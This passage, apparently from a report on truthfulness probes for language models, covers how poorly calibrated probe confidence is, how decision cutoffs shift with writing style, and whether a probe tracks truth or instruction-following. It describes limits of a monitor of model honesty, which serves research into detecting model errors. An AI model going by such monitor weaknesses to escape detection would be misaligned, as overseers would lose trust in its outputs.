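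This difference also affects how to judge the probe on misspelled or reordered questions. A model might become less certain when a question is hard to read, so the probe's score need not stay the same, but it should follow the entropy of new samples. Like semantic entropy, the score can't reveal mistakes that the model makes consistently.

### What a probe's confidence shows

Mishra and colleagues found that a probe's output, though it looks like a probability, was a poor guide to how often statements were correct. They sorted predictions by confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap was 0.341 for the raw scores and 0.135 after they rescaled the scores using labelled examples. A common standard for good calibration is 0.05.

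The best cutoff between "correct" and "incorrect" also changed with the writing style, from 0.04 to 1.00 for one model. A shift that affects all statements equally could cause this. For example, adding 2 to every $\theta^\top h$ raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.88. The AUROC doesn't change, but the probabilities no longer mean the same thing. Anyone using the probe therefore needs labelled examples of the new style before interpreting its confidence as a probability.

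For the two larger models, the probe was also no better at ranking answers than asking the model whether its answer was correct.

A probe's high confidence means that a hidden state resembles those of the statements labelled true during training, but those statements may have had more in common than truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines training examples in which the true answer is always the one the instructions call for. A probe trained on them can learn to track either truth or the instructions, and more examples of the same kind won't show which it learned. To find out, researchers need cases in which the instructions call for a false answer.
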